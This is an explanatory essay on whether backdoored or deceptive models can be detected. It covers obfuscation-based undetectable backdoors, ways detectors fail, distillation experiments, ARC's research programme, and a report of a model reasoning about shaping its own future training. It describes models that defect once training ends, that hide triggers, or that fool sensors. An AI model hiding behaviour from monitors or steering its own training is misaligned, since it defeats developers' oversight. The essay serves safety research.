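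The attacker draws $K$ at random and lets $f$ be an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function. After seeing the trigger, it writes another program that uses the damaged key on every input except $x^*$, where it returns the opposite of the correct bit. The obfuscated version of this program is $f^*$. The proof adds an intermediate program $\tilde f$, which has the same design as $f^*$ but returns the correct bit on $x^*$. It then connects the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps, where $\approx$ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart:

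$$(f,x)\;\approx\;(f,x^*)\;\approx\;(\tilde f,x^*)\;\approx\;(f^*,x^*)$$

- **From $(f,x)$ to $(f,x^*)$.** Both inputs are random draws from the same distribution, and the attacker fixed $f$ before either draw, so the two pairs have identical distributions. This step relies on the rules of the game and needs no cryptography.
- **From $(f,x^*)$ to $(\tilde f,x^*)$.** The programs have different designs but return the same output on every input. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides the difference in design.
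- **From $(\tilde f,x^*)$ to $(f^*,x^*)$.** The programs differ in one stored bit, which is correct in $\tilde f$ and flipped in $f^*$. The damaged key reveals nothing useful about the correct bit, so a test that noticed the flip would break the pseudorandom function, and with it the assumption about one-way functions.

A detector that could tell the clean pair from the backdoored one would have to succeed at one of these steps, which would break one of the assumptions. The random trigger that gave the defender a chance also makes the first step of the proof work.

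The honest function in this proof is an obfuscated program, as in the whole-model theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks still cannot follow most of what happens inside them. The proof doesn't show that looser obfuscation would defeat a detector, but it does rule out any general method guaranteed to work however obfuscated the model is.

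The attacker in Theorem 5.5 also writes the backdoored function directly, which an attacker who can only label training examples cannot do. Kaneko tested this weaker attacker on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply with a fixed hostile phrase whenever a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples tried to learn the rule.

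When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, as in lattice cryptography, both groups' accuracy stayed at about 50%. The attacked models still fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, so they had memorised triggers without learning the rule. These defenders started with labelled examples of triggers, whereas the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has one suspect input. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the backdoored model itself. This worked as well as true labels when a trigger consisted of one or two secret strings, but with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

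### A detector that reads the mechanism

The relearning detector uses only the outputs of the function it checks, so it would work equally well with black-box access. Christiano and colleagues' result on decision trees, Theorem 6.1, instead uses the function's structure.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most $s$ leaves. The detector runs the tree on the suspect input, counts the different bits the tree checked, and flags the input if there were too many.

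To see why this is enough, let $k$ be the depth of the leaf that the trigger reaches in the original tree, and $k^*$ the depth of the leaf it reaches in the backdoored tree. Reaching both leaves fixes at most $k+k^*$ bits of the input, so at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs reach both. The two trees disagree on every one of these inputs, because they disagree on the trigger and each leaf has only one output. Since a valid backdoor changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs,

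$$2^{-(k+k^*)}\le\varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, at least one of the two leaves must be deep, and it is almost always the one in the backdoored tree. The original tree has at most $s$ leaves, so those that each receive at most a fraction $\delta/s$ of inputs together receive at most a fraction $\delta$, and a random trigger will rarely land in one.

For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a tolerated error rate of 1%, the detector flags any input that reaches a leaf receiving at most one in 100,000 inputs, which means a leaf at depth 17 or more. The proof has a demanding condition, that $\varepsilon$ be below $\delta^2/s^2$, or one in ten billion here. But checking an input takes no longer than running the tree on it once.

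No learning algorithm could be this fast, because a learner has to see examples and this detector uses none. As far as Christiano and colleagues are aware, no one knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn small decision trees from random examples alone. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it may choose the inputs, and a defender who holds the tree can run the tree on any input. Small trees were therefore already known to be efficiently defendable through learning, but a defender using the depth check needs far less computation, because it only examines how the tree produced its output.

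Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic. As with the vault detector, a harmless but unusual input can set it off. Here that happens when the input reaches a rare leaf, but the limit on the size of the tree keeps the rate of such false alarms below $\delta$.

In a decision tree, the depth of a leaf shows how rarely inputs reach it. Other kinds of function can hide this. For example, Thomas Read found a backdoor for a Boolean formula that passes a check for unusual combinations of inputs at each logic gate. The original formula returns 1 when the last two bits, $x_{n-1}$ and $x_n$, are both 1. The backdoored formula also returns 1 when every bit except $x_n$ is 1, so the two differ on a single input. If the backdoored formula is written in the obvious way, one part of it tests whether the first $n-1$ bits are all 1. With 31 bits, a random input would activate that part about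 once in a billion times, which makes this version of the backdoor easy to spot.

But Read rewrote the formula to mix this test with the ordinary one at every stage. The formula behaves exactly as before, but on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of input values at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. A mechanistic detector for formulas might therefore have to rewrite the formula before judging it, and nobody has a general way to find the right rewriting.

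Formulas of polynomial size can compute the same functions as shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. The main question Christiano and colleagues leave open is whether these formulas are efficiently defendable. Defence by learning won't answer it. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, recounts a proof that no efficient algorithm can learn these formulas if a problem related to factoring large numbers is hard. Under similar assumptions, the same holds for constant-depth circuits of majority gates, which return 1 when most of their inputs are 1 and closely resemble simple artificial neurons. Theorem 5.5 doesn't settle the question about formulas either, because its obfuscated circuits need not be shallow.

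If shallow circuits turned out to be efficiently defendable, they would be the first natural class known to be defendable but not learnable. The existing examples are artificial, such as a class of random functions that differ so much from each other that the attacker cannot find a valid backdoor. Detectors could then succeed on a broad class of models where relearning is infeasible. If shallow circuits turned out not to be efficiently defendable, the barrier would extend from general programs to much simpler ones.

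### From random triggers to deceptive models

In a 2024 post on the analogy between backdoors and deception, researchers at the Alignment Research Center say they think the positive results on relearning and voting probably would not carry over to a deceptive model.

One is that the cue is not random, because a deceptive model switches behaviour when its own reasoning leads it to conclude that, for example, training is over. In the game, the trigger comes from the same distribution as the examples the defender learns from, and the bound of $d/m$ limits the learner's average error over that distribution. If the cue appears only after deployment, the bound does not apply to it. The relearned model might do anything on such an input, including what the deceptive model does.

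The other reason is that learning may have produced the deception. A defender who trains a new model on the suspect model's behaviour could get another deceptive model. The two models would then agree on the cue, and the detector would not flag it. A different form of regularisation might not help either. Some researchers worry that training favours deceptive models because reasoning about goals and consequences is a general strategy that works across many tasks. If they are right, a method that favours general strategies might also favour deception.

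Experiments on distillation, in which developers train a student model on a teacher's outputs, give some evidence about what relearning removes. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained three common words, "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused 99% to 100% of such requests. Students trained on text the teachers wrote refused at most 3% of them, close to their rate before distillation. A detector that compared a student's response with its teacher's would have found a difference on nearly all of these requests.

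The result depended on what the students learned from. Students trained to match the teacher's full next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average, and 85.5% in the worst case, although none had seen an example of the backdoor. The relearning detector in Theorem 4.1 uses only output labels, which are closer to written text than to probabilities. A defender who used the probabilities to learn faster could end up copying the backdoor.

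Broader changes to the teacher survived both kinds of training. Mansurov and colleagues trained one teacher on science questions and then had it answer unrelated instructions. A small student trained on those answers improved from 50.0% to 57.3% on held-out science questions, whereas the student of a teacher without the science training fell slightly, to 49.2%. Their explanation is that a broad change affects almost all of the teacher's output, while a backdoor affects it only when the trigger is present. Relearning might therefore expose a deceptive model that behaves badly only in response to a specific cue, but miss one whose bad behaviour comes from goals that influence everything it writes. The students started from clean models, and nothing in their training rewarded deception, so these experiments only partly test ARC's worry about relearning.

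Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a detector could recognise the computation a model uses to infer that it is no longer in training, the cue would not need to be random. The detector could rely on this computation being active on the cue and inactive on most ordinary inputs. The depth check does something similar for decision trees, but the researchers admit that they have few other examples.

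ARC judges that whole-model inspection and runtime detection are computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions. Its researchers think runtime detection may still be possible in practice, depending on the form of regularisation. It might even be possible in the worst case if the detector can use information about how the model was trained. ARC has since concentrated on finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

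## Deciding whether the theorem applies to the models in question

The hardness theorems all assume a builder who wants to hide something, can choose a secret at random and controls what goes into the model. How much they matter for a particular model depends on how a bad version of it could have arisen. A malicious supplier could have built it, or ordinary training could have produced it by accident. The model could also have steered its own training by choosing outputs based on how training on them would change it.

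| Source of the bad model | What sets the weights | Where a secret key could be | Bearing of the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious supplier | The supplier | With the supplier, out of the inspector's reach | Direct, for the classes of model they cover |
| Ordinary training | Training on the developer's data | Nowhere, because nobody drew one | By analogy only |
| A model that steers its own training | Training on outputs the model chose | In weights and outputs that the developer holds | In between |

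### Who could have hidden something

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies dishonest trainers because many companies pay a specialist to train their models or build on models from a few large laboratories. The theorems apply directly to such suppliers. In the paper's construction, the dishonest trainer uses the same data and the same procedure for updating the weights as an honest one, and differs only in how it generates the random numbers in the first layer. A buyer could therefore audit all the data and repeat every update without finding anything wrong. But the buyer could rule out this particular backdoor by generating the first layer itself and checking that it came back unchanged.

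No white-box theorem so far applies to large language models with ordinary, unobfuscated weights. This gives a buyer little reassurance if the supplier is hostile, because a hostile supplier has good reason to look for a construction that works on the models it sells.

A laboratory that trains its own model does not face an attacker's key or deliberate obfuscation, and it has evidence that a buyer lacks. In the attack that uses obfuscated circuits, a defender with the attacker's key could easily tell the backdoored function from the original. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope that a record of the training process might help a laboratory in a similar way, but they do not offer a method.

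In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported for the safety lab Apollo Research that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

A model that reasons like this with bad goals would have an attacker's motive but much weaker means, because it chooses its outputs while the training algorithm determines how the weights change in response. It therefore resembles Kaneko's attacker, who can install only trigger rules that a defender with the same labelled examples could learn. The match is imperfect because the developer would not know which examples to label as triggers.

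The model would also have trouble keeping a key secret from the developer, because it can only store the key in its weights or write it into its outputs, and the developer has both. An outside attacker can keep the key on a private computer. This changes if the model also writes the training code, chooses the random numbers or handles its successor's weights. It could then do what a supplier can, and the theorems would apply directly to the successor.

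### Two reasons for the same answer

The analogy with ordinary training would be much closer if hard cases could arise without an adversary. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa have shown that a common network component already carries cryptographic hardness, though what it makes hard to find is pairs of inputs with similar outputs, not bad behaviour. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, looked for a closer parallel in number theory. His example, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a whole number $n$ is prime. The tester picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

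$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when $n$ has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for most choices of $a$. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$.

A number passes for every $a$ exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially, since its only prime factor is $n$ itself. The number 561 meets it through a coincidence among its factors:

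$$560 = 2\times 280 = 10\times 56 = 16\times 35.$$

Fermat's little theorem states that $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime $p$, unless $p$ divides $a$. Because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, unless that prime divides $a$. Multiplying by $a$ shows that $a^{561}$ and $a$ have the same remainder when divided by any of the three primes (if the prime divides $a$, both remainders are zero), and therefore also when divided by their product, 561. The test passes primes and Carmichael numbers for different reasons, and what it checks doesn't show which reason applies.

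Christiano worries that a model that predicts what cameras will record might work in a similar way. In the vault example, it might predict a picture of a safe diamond both when the diamond is safe and when someone has tampered with every camera consistently, with nothing in its calculation to show which is the case. This might cause no trouble in training, where nearly all good pictures are genuine. The danger comes when a planner searches for actions that the model predicts will look good and that also meet some other requirement.

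Testing for primes is an example of how quickly such a search can go wrong. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes the Fermat test for every $a$ is prime more than 99% of the time. But suppose the planner wants a number in this range that has at least two digits and ends in 5. None of these numbers is prime, because all are divisible by 5. Only 1,105 and 2,465 pass for every $a$, so the planner will choose one of them.

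A model in this position would not be deceptive in the usual sense. As Christiano puts it, the model in some sense "doesn't know" whether anyone has tampered with the cameras, so it could not give an honest answer. The consequences could be just as bad as those of deception, and a detector for changes of mechanism is supposed to catch this case too.

### Why the example falls short of a counterexample

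Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, when $n$ is an odd prime, only $1$ and $-1$ give a remainder of 1 when squared. The tester starts from $a^{n-1}$, which leaves a remainder of 1, and keeps halving the exponent. For $n=561$ and $a=2$, the remainders are:

| Exponent | 560 | 280 | 140 | 70 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of $2^{\text{exponent}}$ on division by 561 | 1 | 1 | 67 | 166 | 263 |

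The remainder 67 gives 1 when squared, but it is neither 1 nor 560 (which is the same as $-1$ here), so 561 cannot be prime. At most a quarter of the possible values of $a$ fail to expose a given composite number, so ten random choices leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. Another test, a randomised version of AKS, replaces $a$ with $a+X$, where $X$ is an unknown, and checks whether $(a+X)^n$ equals $a+X^n$ after reducing all coefficients to their remainders on division by $n$. This holds exactly when $n$ is prime. To keep the calculation short, the tester sets $X^r=1$ for some small $r$, and composite numbers still fail with high probability.

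One standard way of calculating $2^{561}$ by repeated squaring goes through the exponents 35, 70, 140 and 280. Someone who recorded every step of the Fermat test would therefore have the number 67, which can be used to show that 561 is composite. But they would need to know a fact about square roots to see why 67 mattered. Similarly, an inspector with white-box access to a model could have the evidence in the activations but not know what to look for.

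A full counterexample would be a function that can give the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, with no known efficient way to tell which one produced the output on a given input. The Fermat test doesn't qualify, because efficient tests can tell primes from the composite numbers that also pass it, and Christiano knew of no function that did qualify. He still worries that a system could learn a weak test like Fermat's when no one has a way to find a stronger one. People knew the Fermat test long before the first fast and reliable tests appeared in the 1970s. An automatic method for turning the Fermat test into a reliable one would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he calls a tall order.

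But he doesn't rule it out. The stronger test might have a short description in terms of the weaker one, such as a list of which parts to randomise, and he finds this especially plausible for AKS. If that list took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the better test might take little more work than finding the original. He chose primality because it seemed the most hopeless case, and said that success there would make him considerably more optimistic.

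Another of his examples matches workers to jobs. A square table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random number in each cell where the worker can do the job and a zero everywhere else. The table's determinant, a single number that a computer can calculate quickly, is always zero if there is no way to give every worker a different job they can do, and almost never zero if there is. A nonzero determinant therefore shows that a full assignment exists without identifying one. This undermines the intuition that a hidden structure must appear somewhere in the calculation if it affects a program's behaviour.

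Around the start of 2023, Christiano estimated a chance of about 20% that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He thought the failure to find counterexamples was only weak evidence for this, because the claim covers all circuits and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to test it. He still considered 20% high enough to keep the question a priority. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a change of direction in 2025 towards the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

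### Replies to the example

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the Fermat example shows a lack of capability, not a failure of alignment. If no Carmichael number appears in training, the system has no way to learn to tell one from a prime, just as it could not learn about tampering that relied on an undiscovered force of nature. The commenter proposed catching such a case and adding it to the training data, and added that a system can hardly tamper with cameras by a method it doesn't know about.

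Christiano replied that he was worried about tampering that follows from the same rules the model already uses to make good predictions. The model can run the test to predict that 561 will pass, and a planner can try random actions until one passes. This answers the objection that the system must know the method, since a search needs only the prediction that the result will look good. He wasn't worried about undiscovered forces, because a system that can't predict their effects would not choose actions that exploit them. Adding examples to the training data would help only if someone noticed the tampering in time and training could then find a rule that separated the cases. Both agreed that such a model would be very strange.

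Another reader asked how a human could distinguish the mechanisms if the AI system can't do so even in principle. If the human can't either, the reader argued, the request may be incoherent, and designers should plan for that, for instance by averaging over several ways of making the concept precise. Primality is a reason to doubt this argument, because "prime" was a clear concept before anyone had a fast and reliable test, and anyone could check a small number by trying all its possible factors. "The diamond is really there" also seems clear enough, even if no efficient procedure can extract it from a model's predictions. The argument is stronger for concepts such as "the usual reason", which nobody has yet defined.

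A third comment distinguished two claims. The first is that an efficient method for telling the mechanisms apart exists. The second is that an efficient procedure can find this method by examining the model. For primes, the first claim is true and the second is unresolved. Christiano thought the second was implausible as stated, because someone could give the procedure an obfuscated program. He hoped for a weaker version, in which training could find an explanation alongside the model.

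### The case that training leaves evidence

There are also reasons to doubt that the theorem applies to models produced by ordinary training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa observe that almost all known cryptographic systems depend on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, such as finite groups, and that a small change in the implementation can destroy their security. Neural networks and other systems that learn from noisy data can't easily express these operations, and looser constructions have almost always proved insecure. Consistent with this, Kaneko's attempts to teach language models a lattice-style trigger rule by fine-tuning failed, so it would be surprising if training produced such a rule by accident.

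This is good evidence against precise cryptographic objects, but much weaker evidence against cases like the Fermat test, which is short and which Carmichael numbers pass by coincidence. The looser obfuscation that ARC researchers expect in trained networks also doesn't have to be cryptographic to defeat current detectors.

A model must itself compute whatever it hides. On AXRP (2023), Mark Xu described the standard example of a deceptive system as one that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no in training, but the system eventually finds a situation in deployment where the answer is yes. The model can't identify these opportunities in advance, so it has to run the check during training and testing too. A detector could therefore look for the check before the model has misbehaved.

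But a model can compute something in a form that no one can read. The backdoored program in the obfuscated-circuit attack also checks whether each input is the trigger, and no efficient detector can find that check. The argument from computation therefore works only if training leaves the check in readable form. Cryptographic constructions are so rigid that training is unlikely to produce provable concealment, but researchers may still be unable to read what it does produce.

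The argument also fails for a model that, like the Fermat test, never makes the distinction. Christiano's partial answer is to make the cameras so robust that nobody could fool them by accident. A plan that fooled them would then have to come from a process aimed at fooling them, and a detector might recognise that process even if the prediction looked the same as usual. He considers this step difficult, since a planner might find successful plans without distinguishing why they succeed. He also found no easy way to adapt the primality example to this setting, which suggests the setting may pose a different problem.

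If a model decides when to defect, the case that training leaves usable evidence seems stronger than the case for accidental hardness, because researchers can look for the decision itself. Accidental hardness is more plausible for a model whose predictions don't separate success from tampering, since there may be nothing to find. Researchers who want to catch both kinds of model should estimate their chances separately for each.

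### When detection is still the better bet

A simple calculation shows how likely hard cases would have to be before a funder should prefer something else. Let $h$ be the probability that the models in question contain hard cases. Suppose that a detection programme succeeds with probability $s$ if they don't and never succeeds if they do. An alternative programme costs the same and succeeds with probability $a$ either way. Detection has the better chance when

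$$s(1-h)>a, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad h<1-\frac{a}{s}.$$

With illustrative values of $s=0.3$ and $a=0.1$, the threshold for $h$ is two thirds. If $h$ is 50%, detection succeeds 15% of the time and the alternative 10%. If $h$ is 80%, detection succeeds 6% of the time. The threshold depends heavily on $s$, the chance that detection succeeds in the favourable case. It falls to one half if $s$ is 0.2 and to one sixth if $s$ is 0.12. If $s$ is below $a$, the alternative is better even when hard cases are impossible.

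Christiano's 20% is the probability he gives to a universal claim, which a single contrived circuit could refute even if no trained model contained anything like it. It is not the probability that detection will be possible, so setting $h$ at 80% would be a mistake. Suppose the universal claim has an 80% chance of failing and, if it fails, hard cases have a 50% chance of appearing in the models that matter. Then $h$ is 40%, and detection succeeds 18% of the time. When a platform screens models from hostile suppliers and a white-box theorem covers that class of models, $h$ is close to one for whole-model inspection, so the alternative is the better choice for almost any $a$.

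The assumption that detection never works where hard cases exist may be too pessimistic. Christiano thinks that even if some mechanisms are indistinguishable, the resulting problems could be manageable for a long time, possibly even after systems become fairly superhuman. If detection still succeeded 5% of the time in the hard case, the threshold would rise from 67% to 80%.

The alternative may also do worse where hard cases exist. Let $b$ be its probability of success there, with $a$ now its probability of success elsewhere. If detection again never works in the hard case, it stays ahead as long as

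$$h<\frac{s-a}{s-a+b}.$$

With $s=0.3$ and $a=0.1$ as before, the threshold moves as follows:

| Alternative's success where hard cases exist ($b$) | Detection is ahead while $h$ is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 91% |
| 0% | 100% |

If the alternative always fails where detection fails, hard cases give no reason to switch, however likely they are.

Christiano's post for ARC suggests that many alternatives are close to the bottom of this table. If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, training can't find one, so rewarding a model for honest answers about tampering won't work. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, also fails if the best plans depend on a predictor that nobody can see into. That failure may be less dangerous, since it might only leave developers with a weaker system than their competitors have. Making the cameras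 physically harder to fool doesn't require anyone to tell mechanisms apart, so its chances of working might be nearly the same in both cases. A funder who switches from detectors to training in honest answers because hard cases might exist is choosing an approach that the same cases would defeat.

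## First option: keep the guarantee and weaken the assumptions

The proof that no efficient detector can protect general circuits assumes an attacker who chooses the original function, obfuscates it and keeps the key secret. Researchers who still want a provable guarantee can drop one of these assumptions and ask whether an efficient detector then exists. The guarantee would be narrower, but it could still cover a laboratory that trains its own models.

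### Four changes to the game

In 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center suggested four ways to change the game that Christiano and colleagues had defined:

1. A learning algorithm produces the original function from a dataset.
2. The attacker chooses the trigger, which must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check.
3. The attacker has a limited computing budget.
4. The defender sees a record of the attacker's computation.

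ARC offered these as open questions, without theorems, but the existing proof gives some idea of what each would do.

If the original function has to come from a learning algorithm, the attacker can't start from an obfuscated program. The impossibility proof works because both the original and backdoored functions are obfuscated. An obfuscated backdoored function would stand out next to an ordinary learned one, so the attacker would need another way to hide the backdoor. If the attacker may also alter part of the dataset, the game becomes data poisoning, which is close to the setting Kaneko studied.

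The condition on the trigger makes the game more like deception, where the cue isn't chosen at random. If ordinary inputs rarely satisfy the condition, a defender with unlimited time could win by checking every input. An efficient defender doesn't have time for that check, so it would have to find signs of the condition in the function's own computation.

Limiting the attacker's compute helps only if the limit is tight. The attack on circuits already runs in polynomial time, so a polynomial limit would not stop it. A limit close to the compute used in ordinary training might stop it, since obfuscating large programs still takes far too much computation.

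### What the training record adds

A defender who can see a record of the attacker's computation can defeat the known attack. The defender uses the secret key in the record to compute the original function's answer for the suspect input, then compares it with the output of the function it received. The two differ in exactly the backdoored rounds, however well the attacker obfuscated the program.

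Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, applies similar reasoning to neural networks. He writes that analysing a network's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate them adversarially. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and note each new structure as it appears in the weights.

Ordinary training has no key to find, so the argument needs another step. Christiano argues that finding the plain version of a circuit is no harder than finding the obfuscated one, so he thinks that if gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error) can find the obfuscated version, it can also find the plain one. This is clearly true when a person obfuscates a program, because the person starts from the plain version. It is less obvious for gradient descent, which might reach an unreadable circuit without passing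 through a readable one.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a fuller argument, comparing the search for a model with the search for its explanation. If the explanation takes no more parameters than the model, a random search for the explanation would take no longer than a random search for the model. If training instead improves the model through many small changes, the explanation must be updated along with it, and each update must be no larger than the corresponding change to the model. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for this kind of local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

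But an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A regularity in how the grid behaves might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano answers that the pattern matters only if it often arises by chance from a random grid. A search that uses as much computing time as the simulation should then find it just as quickly. He therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. When he wrote this, he had neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a clear counterexample.

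The training record is less useful against hardness that arises by accident. Someone could watch a search find the Fermat test and learn nothing about the better tests that detect Carmichael numbers. A buyer of a finished model usually has no training record, and even a laboratory may lack one. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out that a company might keep building on a base model it trained years earlier, and that ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch.

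### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

Watching training is useful only if there is an explanation to find. ARC is confident that there is one because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's principle into a formal conjecture about circuits.

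The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $Z(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If $C$ shuffled all the bit strings at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The probability that none of them did would be about

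$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n},$$

which for $n=10$ is about $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns $n$ final zeros into $n$ final ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

- for every $C$ with property $Z$, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
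- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The advice string is an explanation, but it doesn't have to be a proof. For example, a circuit might leave the first $n$ bits alone and scramble the other $2n$. There are $2^n$ settings of the scrambled bits that end in $n$ zeros, and each has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of being mapped to a string that also ends in $n$ zeros. Such a circuit therefore has property $Z$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, but the same explanation fits those that don't, so it may wrongly accept them too. The conjecture allows such mistakes as long as they affect few random circuits.

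Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has property $Z$ for a clear reason, the advice string can contain the original circuit, the reason, and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier can then rerun the obfuscator, confirm that it outputs the obfuscated circuit $C$, and check the reason. The conjecture is only that such a string exists. An inspector with only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to find it.

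The conjecture is open and looks very hard to prove or refute. Deciding whether a circuit has property $Z$ is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every formula with no solution has a short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. But because NP = coNP would make the conjecture true, refuting the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may be impossible, since a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property $Z$ purely by chance. ARC therefore suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics.

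One reader showed that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to 100%, although the verifier's running time might grow exponentially as the share of mistakes shrinks. The reader was inclined to think the conjecture false. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, replied that the stronger version seemed plausible if the verifier was allowed that much time, so deriving it would not much reduce his confidence in the principle. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks have explanations and change its research direction.

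### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more practical test of whether someone understands a network, which is whether they can predict its average behaviour at least as well as by running it on random inputs. The intended use is in training. A developer builds a catastrophe detector, a careful but slow system that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, then searches for kinds of input that lead to catastrophes and trains the model to avoid them. This requires estimating how often catastrophes happen, and random sampling is a very slow way to do that for rare events.

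ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Finding one catastrophe by direct sampling takes about $10^{18}$ inputs. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million samples in total. These estimates are rough because each condition would occur only about once. With 100 million samples per condition, the typical error in the product of the estimates falls to about 17%, and the total is still a tiny fraction of the samples needed for direct sampling.

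The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a deceptive model made them all hold whenever its cue appeared, a catastrophe could happen once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as if they were independent. Sampling each condition separately would give the same three frequencies in both cases, so the estimator has to establish independence from the model's structure. Winer describes the aim as breaking a model into simple pieces that cannot conspire.

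An estimate of this kind is mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the model's structure and not from an assumption that unseen inputs resemble the ones already tried. Suppose that a simple analysis of a model with $n$-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the model returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 known outputs and leaves the rest at 0 until the structure gives a reason to change them. If the model does always return 1, the estimator can't give the right answer without an explanation of why. This is an odd way to study most systems, but a deceptive model's behavior on test inputs is a poor guide to its behavior on the rest.

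The matching sampling principle says that, for every network architecture, there is a mechanistic estimator $G$ that does at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$. Its input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and the estimator has to predict the average output over $x$ for a random context. For every $\theta$ there must be an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a constant multiple of $\theta$, such that

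$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the expected error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs of the network, and the estimator may take about as long as those runs would. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the comparison is with 10,000 runs. The context is there because, if there were only one average to predict, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

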